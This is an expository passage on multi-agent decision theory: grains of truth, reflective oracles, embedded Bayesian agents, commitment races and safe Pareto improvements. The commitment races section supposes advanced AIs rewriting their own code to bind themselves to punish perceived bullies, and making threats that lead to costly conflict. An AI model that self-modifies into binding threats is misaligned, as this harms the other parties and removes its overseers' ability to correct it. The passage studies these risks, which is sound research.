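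Finding priors that meet the condition is much harder. Suppose Alice has a list of policies that Bob might follow, and works out her best reply. Bob's prior contains a grain of truth only if her reply is on his list of policies that she might follow. He can add it, but this changes his beliefs, so his best reply may become a policy that is not on her list. If she adds that policy, her best reply may change again. The players need a set of policies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which policy in the set the other player follows.

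Some small sets have this property. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, but defects permanently once anyone defects. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob will start defecting in round 10, and that she hardly discounts later rounds. With the usual payoffs, she should start in round 9, when she can still get 5 instead of 3. Starting in round 8 would give her 5 and then 1, instead of 3 and then 5. Her best reply is therefore another policy in the set. However, the set does not even include tit for tat.

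The set of all policies is too large, because it is uncountable and no prior can give every policy a positive probability. The set of computable policies is countable, but an ideal agent that considers every computable environment is not itself computable, so two such agents would fall outside each other's hypotheses.

Deterministic policies fail in a game called matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match and the second wins otherwise. If both could predict each other perfectly, the first would always copy the second and the second would always do the opposite of the first, which is impossible. The players can predict each other accurately only if they randomise, but a player that maximises expected utility has no reason to randomise unless both sides are exactly equally good.

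Dean Foster and Peyton Young turned this into an impossibility result. If one adds a tiny random amount to every payoff, exact ties have probability zero. The players then stop randomising, so they must either mispredict each other or fail to play their best replies. John Nachbar proved that, in a broad class of games, no set of policies can meet four conditions at once:

- Players can learn to predict every policy in the set.
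- The set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- It always contains a nearly best reply.
- For every randomising policy, it contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomising policy gives at least some minimum probability.

### Reflective oracles

It took 22 years to find a large set with a grain of truth. The solution uses a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. An oracle ordinarily cannot answer all such questions about programs that consult it, but a reflective oracle can because it sometimes answers at random.

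The oracle answers the question "On input x, does program T output 1 with a probability greater than p?" It answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program might ask an oracle whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make the program always output 0, and always answering no would make it always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly, so there is no contradiction. If the threshold were 30%, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, so that the program output 1 with a probability of exactly 30%.

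Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle exists whose answers are consistent for all programs at once. If a program may run forever without an output, the oracle divides the probability of that happening among the possible outputs.

With a reflective oracle, Alice can find out how likely Bob is to make a given move without simulating him. She asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to a range of about 0.001. Bob's program may be asking similar questions about hers, but this doesn't cause an infinite regress because neither program has to run the other.

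She can also use the oracle to choose between actions a and b. If their values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1, she writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (1 + V(a) − V(b))

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. The answer is yes if a is better and no if b is better. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and she loses nothing by acting on the answer. This matters because no finite calculation can confirm an exact tie between two estimated values.

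Wyeth and colleagues use these tools to build a set with a grain of truth:

1. The set contains every policy that a randomising program with access to the oracle can follow. This includes all computable policies.
2. One can list these programs, so a player can hold a prior that gives a positive weight to each policy in the set. The player can use the oracle to forecast the others' moves from this prior.
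3. The player can then find a best reply by comparing actions in the way just described. This reply is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it is in the set.
4. If all players reason in this way, each gives positive probability to what the others really do.

Nachbar's result does not apply to this set, which fails his last condition. The set contains a policy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the t-th program on the list and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the set appears on the list, so in at least one round it takes an action that this policy never takes. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because it adds arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs, and these payoffs are computable. The oracle's answers about programs that never halt are also not fully determined, and they can shift the players' beliefs by just enough to create an exact tie.

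### What the players learn, and what they would need to compute

In a known, computable game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with this prior eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds eventually show heads about half the time.

If the game itself is unknown, Bayesian players can get stuck, because a player that wrongly believes an action is disastrous will never try it. For this case, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, a method that makes players explore:

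1. Pick one hypothesis about the environment at random, according to its current probability.
2. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until the discounted value of the remaining rounds has fallen to a chosen fraction of what it was. If payoffs lose 1% of their value per round and the fraction is one half, this takes 69 rounds.
3. Update on what has happened and pick again, using fractions that shrink towards zero over time.

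They prove that some policies of this kind work in every computable game with several players. For any margin ε, the probability that each player is within ε of its best possible reply to the others tends to 1. The players don't need to know the rules at the start, or even that there are other players.

This strong result about prediction does not guarantee good outcomes, because players who predict each other perfectly may still defect forever in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

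The players' policies are also only "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right value, but without indicating how close the latest guess is. For example, one can guess that a program will never halt and change the guess if it does. The guess is eventually right, but an observer may never know that it is final. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an ordinary computer could approximate these players' choices more and more closely. But a player that has to move by a deadline would have to act on a guess of unknown accuracy.

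The players also have to share an oracle. Different reflective oracles can give different answers, so sharing one settles in advance some of what the players would otherwise have to coordinate on. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis is a whole universe λ, which gives probabilities both for what the agent will do and for what it will then observe. The agent updates on its actions as well as its observations, whereas an ordinary Bayesian player treats its own choice as separate from the world it is trying to predict.

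Let h be the history so far and ρ(a | h) the overall probability the agent gives to taking action a. If it takes a, the weight of each universe becomes

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

and its probability for the next observation e is

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a), summed over all universes λ.

When an agent takes an action, it therefore gives more weight to universes in which it was likely to take that action. If another agent tends to cooperate in the universes where this one does, cooperating is evidence that the other will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues call such agents embedded Bayesian agents. They choose as EDT recommends, and act as if their choice decided which universe they live in.

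Agents may be similar because they have a common origin, like AI systems built on the same model, or because they have separately found the same solution to a problem. A preference for simple hypotheses also favours similarity, because the description of a universe with two copies of one agent is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of the same complexity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always connects an agent's policy to the rest of its universe.

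The formula for the weights is defined only if ρ(a | h) is above zero, so the agent must give every action some probability after every history, a condition known as a grain of uncertainty. This avoids the division by zero that arises for agents in the $5 and $10 problem. A prior meets the condition if, for example, it includes a universe in which everything happens at random.

### Embedded equilibrium

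In an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent has a policy and a set of beliefs that satisfy two conditions:

- The policy is a best reply according to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions are evidence for.
- The beliefs are within ε of the truth, meaning that the probability they give to any event in the course of play differs from the true probability by at most ε.

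Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents reach an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if they all see every move and know their own payoffs. The result also requires each agent's beliefs to contain a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth about the actual universe, which includes the agent itself. For every ε, there is then a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents are in this equilibrium for the rest of the game. The equilibrium's first condition holds throughout because the agents always play their best replies, and the second eventually holds because of the grain of truth.

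In the exact version of the equilibrium, ε is zero. An agent that is certain to cooperate then gives defection a probability of zero, so the theory defines its beliefs about what would follow from defecting separately, as a limit. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the agent gives probability 1 − δ to mutual cooperation and δ to mutual defection. For any positive δ, the probability that the twin defects if the agent does is δ/δ = 1. As δ shrinks to zero, the agent becomes certain of mutual cooperation but still believes that its twin would defect if it did. It therefore cooperates, and nothing that happens contradicts its beliefs.

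Meulemans and colleagues also show how agents could come to cooperate without knowing at the start that they are twins. Two identical agents play the game repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to protect its reputation. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent assigns a prior probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from a prior over deterministic policies.

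Let mₖ be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior would defect in all of the first k rounds against an opponent that does the same. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

s = α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ).

With these payoffs, cooperating is worth 2s − 1 more than defecting, so an agent cooperates once s exceeds one half. Suppose α is 20%, a tenth of the policies always defect, and in each round half of the other policies that still defect start to cooperate.

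| Rounds of mutual defection so far | mₖ | Probability that the other is a copy | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | −0.60 |
| 1 | 55% | 31% | −0.38 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 43% | −0.13 |
| 3 | 21.25% | 54% | 0.08 |

The agents defect for three rounds and then cooperate forever. Their matching moves, even when both defect, are evidence that they are copies. If α were 1/11 (about 9%) or less, they would never become confident enough and would always defect, which is also an equilibrium of this kind.

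The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity supports a large α, because universes with identical agents have shorter descriptions. This gives a pair of copies more weight than any particular pair of different agents. But there are many more ways for two agents to differ than to be the same, so copies may still be unlikely overall.

An ordinary Bayesian agent could also learn to cooperate here if it gave enough prior weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. It would cooperate because it falsely believed that its choice caused the other agent's, much like Vanessa Kosoy's learner in the repeated Newcomb problem.

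If agents do not know their payoffs in advance, requiring them to be in a subjective embedded equilibrium barely restricts their policies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any game, is such an equilibrium under some beliefs. An agent may falsely believe that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic, and never find out because it never departs. An embedded agent may also keep to its routine because it regards departing as a sign that it lives in a bad universe, even if it does not think departing would cause any harm.

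### Why agents using logical induction defect

Agents can predict each other well and still not treat their own choices as evidence in this way. Abram Demski has observed that agents that base their decisions on logical inductors, which improve their probabilities by computing for longer, more or less settle into correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs. For agents using logical induction, the record of what similar agents have done in similar situations can serve as the signal.

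In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, because a player that receives a recommendation to cooperate always gains by defecting. Demski finds it paradoxical that these agents learn from many similar decisions, yet each ends up with less because it considers only the payoff from its own decision.

An agent in a correlated equilibrium expects the others to carry on as before if it does something unusual, while an agent in an embedded equilibrium may expect similar agents to depart from their usual behaviour too.

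Exploration can determine which of these expectations persists. If two agents that normally defect try cooperating on separate, randomly chosen rounds, each finds that the other defects when it cooperates. Likewise, if twins that normally cooperate defected at independent random times, each would learn that defecting earns 3 while its twin keeps cooperating. The cooperative equilibrium would then be hard to maintain unless the twins explored at the same time. Yet embedded agents need some exploration to correct false beliefs about disaster. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling for this purpose but have not yet done so.

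### Actions or policies

Wyeth and colleagues' players can choose a whole policy in advance, but they gain nothing by doing so. Each player treats the others' policies as fixed rules for responding to what those others have seen, so its own policy affects them only through the moves it makes. As with the oil company, choosing the best action after each history produces the best policy.

Embedded Bayesian agents choose actions using beliefs updated on everything they have seen. Meulemans and colleagues set aside FDT and policy-evidential theory because both are hard to formalise for long sequences of decisions and have little in common with current AI prediction models. Their agents are uncertain which program they are running, so they can cooperate with copies of themselves, as FDT agents do, without supposing that a function gives an output it does not give.

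However, like other EDT agents, embedded agents take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem and refuse to pay in a single counterfactual mugging. In a long series of muggings they might pay, because paying is evidence that they are the kind of agent that pays, and therefore that Omega will reward them when a later coin lands heads. This reason weakens as an agent becomes sure of its own policy, and it disappears in the last game.

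Meulemans and colleagues also describe agents that plan only a few moves ahead and assume that after that they will act as they predict. These agents are even further from choosing a policy, since they forecast most of their own future rather than choosing it. They can come close to planning their whole future, but for a fixed planning depth the proof needs an extra condition, which fails for beliefs based on a Solomonoff prior.

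A grain of truth would help an updateless agent less, because it guarantees accuracy only for beliefs that the agent updates. An embedded agent acts on beliefs that improve, but it is dynamically inconsistent, like other EDT agents. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how such an agent could safely rewrite its own decision procedure.

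## When both sides choose policies

An agent that always makes the best reply to what it predicts is easy to exploit, because others can fix a policy first and let it react. In Vladimir Slepnev's number game, which Soares and Fallenstein discuss, two players each write a number from 0 to 10, and each earns that many dollars only if the numbers add up to 10 or less. If a person writes 9, an agent that simulates them perfectly will predict the 9 and write 1, earning $1.

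### Two players who both commit

Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is a Nash equilibrium of this game, from (0, 10) to (10, 0). The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which pair the players choose, so the money goes to the player whose choice the other treats as fixed.

Now suppose both players can choose between two policies. One is to write 9 whatever happens, and the other is to wait and make the best reply. If both wait, assume they split the money evenly.

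| | Other commits to 9 | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to 9 | $0, $0 | $9, $1 |
| Wait | $1, $9 | $5, $5 |

Each player can commit or wait, and the better choice is the opposite of the other player's. In the only equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each commits with probability 80%. Both commit 64% of the time, in which case they get nothing. Each player averages $1.80, but would get $5 if both waited.

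This table has the structure of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

| | Other dares | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves. In a third, each driver dares with probability 1/6, so on average they crash in one game out of 36 and get about 2.67 each. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window before the other commits gets 5. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

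### Costly threats

An agent can also influence others by committing to do something that would hurt itself. Suppose Bob can steal $10 from Alice, and Alice can then spend $20 on a punishment that costs Bob $50. If Alice's policy is to punish theft and Bob knows this, he does not steal. These two policies are a Nash equilibrium, because Bob would lose $40 overall by stealing and Alice never has to pay for the punishment.

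Standard game theory excludes this equilibrium by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the players' strategies must form an equilibrium in every later part of the game, including parts that play never reaches. Once Bob has stolen the money, punishing him would only cost Alice another $20, so she doesn't punish him, and Bob steals because he foresees this.

An updateless agent rejects the requirement. If Alice's policy is to forgive, she loses $10. If her policy is to punish and Bob still steals with probability s, she expects to lose 30s dollars, so punishing is the better policy when s is below 1/3.

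The same reasoning leads an updateless agent to refuse a blackmailer, so the two sides' policies can conflict. Refusing works against the researcher with the virus because the researcher releases it only when confident of being paid. If the researcher were committed to releasing it anyway, and the agent were committed to refusing, each would lose $150 million.

### Demski's argument against coordination by policy

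In 2019 Abram Demski argued, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, that updateless decision theory does not explain how two agents that both follow it could avoid such collisions. The argument has five premises:

1. An updateless agent benefits when others react to its policy, so it wants to settle the policy before it learns what they will do.
2. If the other agent is updateless too, neither reacts. Each chooses as if writing a decision on a slip of paper without looking at the other's slip.
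3. Each agent can try to get ahead by deciding earlier in logical time, so that the other's reasoning has to take its policy into account. But it must then decide after less thought, and in a way simple enough for the other to predict.
4. The agents have no common prior from which they could both work out the same joint plan.
5. The natural explanations of how players come to be in the same equilibrium all involve learning from repeated play, real or imagined.

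Demski concludes that agents need to learn something about each other, at least by calculation, before they can coordinate. He still thinks it is wise for agents to be updateless about ordinary observations, though he is uncomfortable treating logic and observation so differently.

The third premise describes what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". An agent in the race also has less time to search the set of policies, which is much larger than the set of actions. The number game has 11 possible numbers, but there are 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, ways to assign a reply to each number the other player might write. An agent need not commit at once, because waiting can be a policy, but its early beliefs must then be good enough for it to recognize how unreliable they are.

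The fourth premise also counts against theories of morality in which people choose fair rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person they will turn out to be. One updateless agent can coordinate its choices across different observations in this way because it makes them all from a single prior. But different people have similar expectations largely because they have lived in the same world and learned from it. If they set aside everything they have learned, they may not imagine the same set of possible lives.

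A common prior would help a great deal in Chicken. Two agents that knew they would reason identically could compare joint policies. If both dare with probability p, each expects 3 − 12p², which is highest at p = 0, so they would both swerve. This is a much stronger assumption for strangers than for copies or agents with a common design.

The fifth premise is harder to assess. Two FairBots cooperate because of a proof, without any experience of each other. Demski considers such examples special cases that rest on unrealistic assumptions. FairBot's rule also assumes that the players agree on what counts as cooperating, whereas in the number game each player may have a different split in mind. But learning also creates difficulties, because repeated games have many equilibria, some of them very bad. Demski suggests that agents might learn from experience to be updateless, which would make their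 veils more likely to match. He leaves open whether this would help them coordinate.

### Replies to Demski

The commenter Gurkenglas doubted that others could exploit an agent for thinking longer. Suppose a clever driver, expecting the agent to give way, turns into a madman who never swerves. The agent could respond by crashing on purpose. A driver who foresaw this would not have become a madman, so a policy of crashing prevents the situation.

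Gurkenglas then defined an agent that searches for proofs. For each action, it finds the highest payoff it can prove the action guarantees, and it takes the action with the highest guarantee. In Chicken, swerving guarantees at least 1. Daring guarantees only −9 unless the agent can prove that the other driver will swerve, in which case it guarantees 5. The agent therefore dares only if it can prove that the other driver will swerve.

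| Other driver | The agent's move |
|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | Swerve |
| Never swerves | Swerve |
| Swerves unless the agent would swerve for a madman | Swerve |
| Swerves if the agent does not | Dare |

The agent gets a payoff of 3 against its copy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it does at least as well against its copy as it would from mutual cooperation, because it can prove that both will make the same move.

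Wei Dai's counterexample is a human who plays Chicken against this agent, which has vastly more computing power and can simulate the human's decision within its proofs. Dai said that as the human he would not swerve, because the agent would find this out and conclude that swerving was its best option. The human gets 5 and the agent gets 1, just as the person who writes 9 beats the simulator. Gurkenglas agreed that a human who trusts the agent's logic to be consistent can win this way. The agent swerves, rather than crashing on purpose as Gurkenglas had first suggested, because it treats what it proves about the other driver as fixed. To avoid losing this way, it would have to be updateless about logic, which nobody knows how to achieve in general. Dai added that thinking longer can also make an agent too hard to predict, so that it misses chances to cooperate.

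Slepnev replied to Demski that multiplayer games have no best player, because a player's results depend on who else is playing. Another commenter gave a simple proof for games with several equilibria. In Chicken, for example, swerving is the best move against a driver who always dares and the worst against one who always swerves.

Demski accepts this but thinks it misses his complaint. A single agent in an uncertain world also has no action that is best in every possible world, but decision theory can still identify the best action given the agent's beliefs. Game theory does not do this for players, because a Nash equilibrium assumes that they somehow already know which equilibrium they are in. Another participant answered that game theory doesn't need to explain how players reason. It applies even to side-blotched lizards, whose males follow three competing mating strategies without reasoning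 about them, and shows which situations no player can escape alone. This defends game theory as a description of stable behaviour, but it doesn't help an agent in Chicken decide whether to swerve.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) extends the worry from updateless agents to all "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their present options came about. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns about the other's commitments.

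"Before" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others and makes its own choices, not to clock time. Each agent gives way to whatever commitments it has already discovered. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it early, when they know little.

Agents that want to be fair can still end up fighting. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs separately modify themselves to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

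Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource, but the second can use only 50 of them. Nash's rule gives each AI 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If the first AI follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and demands 67, while the second follows Nash's and demands 50, their demands add up to 117. Each then sees the other as a bully that it has committed to punish.

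One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and commit to something more sensible. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have had time to become that sensible. They would all be better off if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner.

Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that a program can bind itself by changing its own code, which makes its commitments easier to keep and to believe. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against or have little reason to care about their reputation. People do fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them. These points show that software could make such commitments more easily than people can, but not how often it would. Kokotajlo was not certain in 2019 that the problem was serious, but in 2020 called it one of the most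 important things to think about.

Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents cannot communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. An agent cannot bluff if the other side can follow its reasoning. Sceptics reply that an agent that knows of others only through abstract reasoning has an enormous number of possible partners. Because these partners would want different and often opposite things, the agent may have no reason to race against any particular one.

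### Looking away, waiting and partial refusal

If an agent is vulnerable because it learns about others' commitments, it could refuse to look at them until it has made its own, so that others would gain nothing by committing first. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed this for artificial superintelligence (ASI), but within four days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that its method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. In the number game, two players who refuse to look at each other's commitments can still both write 9.

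A waiting period could prevent some collisions by letting each side see the other's commitment and withdraw its own before either becomes binding. However, each side might then try to make the other withdraw.

An agent can also choose a policy to which the other side's best reply is a fair demand. Suppose it considers 5 fair in the number game and can foresee the other player's number, d. If d is above 5, the agent accepts the demand with a probability slightly below 5/d by writing 10 − d. The rest of the time it writes 5, which leaves both with nothing. The other player then expects less than $5 from any greedy demand. Against a demand of 6, the agent accepts about 83% of the time and averages about $3.33, so it loses much less money over a small disagreement about fairness than it would if it always refused. The agent can't use this policy if both players fix their demands without looking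 at each other's.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In Chicken, the players could agree to toss a coin to decide who dares, for an average of 3 each. But a player who expects to dare while the other swerves will refuse, because that outcome gives them 5. As *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) points out, even an outsider choosing between Chicken and a sure $5 for each player must consider how the players would play Chicken.

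A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off, however the original game would have gone. The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which are harmless things an agent deliberately comes to care about so that anyone who threatens the agent will target them instead of what it originally valued. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 and later developed the more general idea.

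Making conflict less costly can leave both players worse off, because it can also make conflict more common. Suppose a mediator pays each player $1.50 whenever both write 9 in the number game. Whatever the other player does, committing to 9 is now better than waiting, so both always commit. Each gets $1.50, less than the $1.80 they averaged without the mediator.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by replacing the whole game with one that has the same structure. Their example is Chicken with an extra option for player 2, Concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so nobody expects player 2 to concede. The players agree to proceed as follows:

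1. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. These words are tokens, and have no effect by themselves.
2. They reveal the papers together.
3. They carry out the actions and payments that they have bound themselves to make for that pair of tokens.

| Tokens (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
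| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

Every original payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. This halves the difference between any two outcomes but does not change how a player ranks gambles over them. Each token is therefore the better choice under the same beliefs as before. The mixed equilibrium still has each player daring with probability 1/6, but its average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. Even a player who was sure of winning has no reason to object, because that player still gets 5.

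More generally, two games are isomorphic if their actions can be paired so that each player i's payoff v in one game becomes mᵢv + bᵢ in the other, with mᵢ greater than zero. The argument assumes that players never take strictly dominated actions and that they play isomorphic games in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an earlier paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, states the second assumption formally. That assumption is plausible for players who care only about payoffs, but it could fail if they see one version as a fresh start, or if an agent has committed to daring in real Chicken but not in a game with tokens.

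Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove when players who can make payments have such an improvement available. After removing dominated actions, they compare the remaining outcomes with the highest total payoff possible in the original game. An improvement exists if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- No remaining outcome reaches that total.
- Some player gets the same payoff in every remaining outcome that does reach it. That payoff is the player's highest or lowest among the remaining outcomes, and the player also has at least one other payoff.

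With Concede, the highest total is 8 and the remaining outcomes total at most 6, so an improvement exists. In ordinary Chicken, three outcomes tie for the highest total, 6, and each player's payoff differs across all three. Neither condition holds there, so payments between the players are not enough.

The players can still gain by selling an outsider a security that pays 24 if both tokens say "dare". They agree never to crash, so in that case they both swerve, receive a total of 6, and pay out 24, which still leaves each with −9. After any other pair of tokens, payments between the players reproduce the original payoffs. A buyer who expects each player to write "dare" with probability 1/6 values the security at 24/36, or about 0.67. The players split the price, and their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3. They cannot keep the 24 themselves, because this would make daring less risky. They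 must also hide the price until after play, in case it affects what they expect of each other.

### Agreeing on an improvement

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes players who submit programs that first work out what their default policies would do. If the result would be wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that is better for both players. Renegotiation is guaranteed to leave the players no worse off only if their default policies stay the same. As in the mediator example, players might choose more aggressive defaults if they expect renegotiation to soften the consequences.

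Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Combining tokens with payments made improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did. Because the payoffs were random, the results do not show how often improvements would exist in real conflicts.

A game may also have many safe improvements, and the players must agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make this harder, because they let players shift gains between them. Two agents could therefore race to commit to the improvement each prefers. The stakes are lower than in the original race, because players who fail to agree can still play the original game. But they then risk the same crash.

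In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that safe improvements can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness. Such improvements would help Kokotajlo's two AIs, whose standards of fairness differ. But AIs, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule them out. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, CLR held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies could make the adoption of safe improvements more likely, and participants stressed that the basic concepts still need clarifying.
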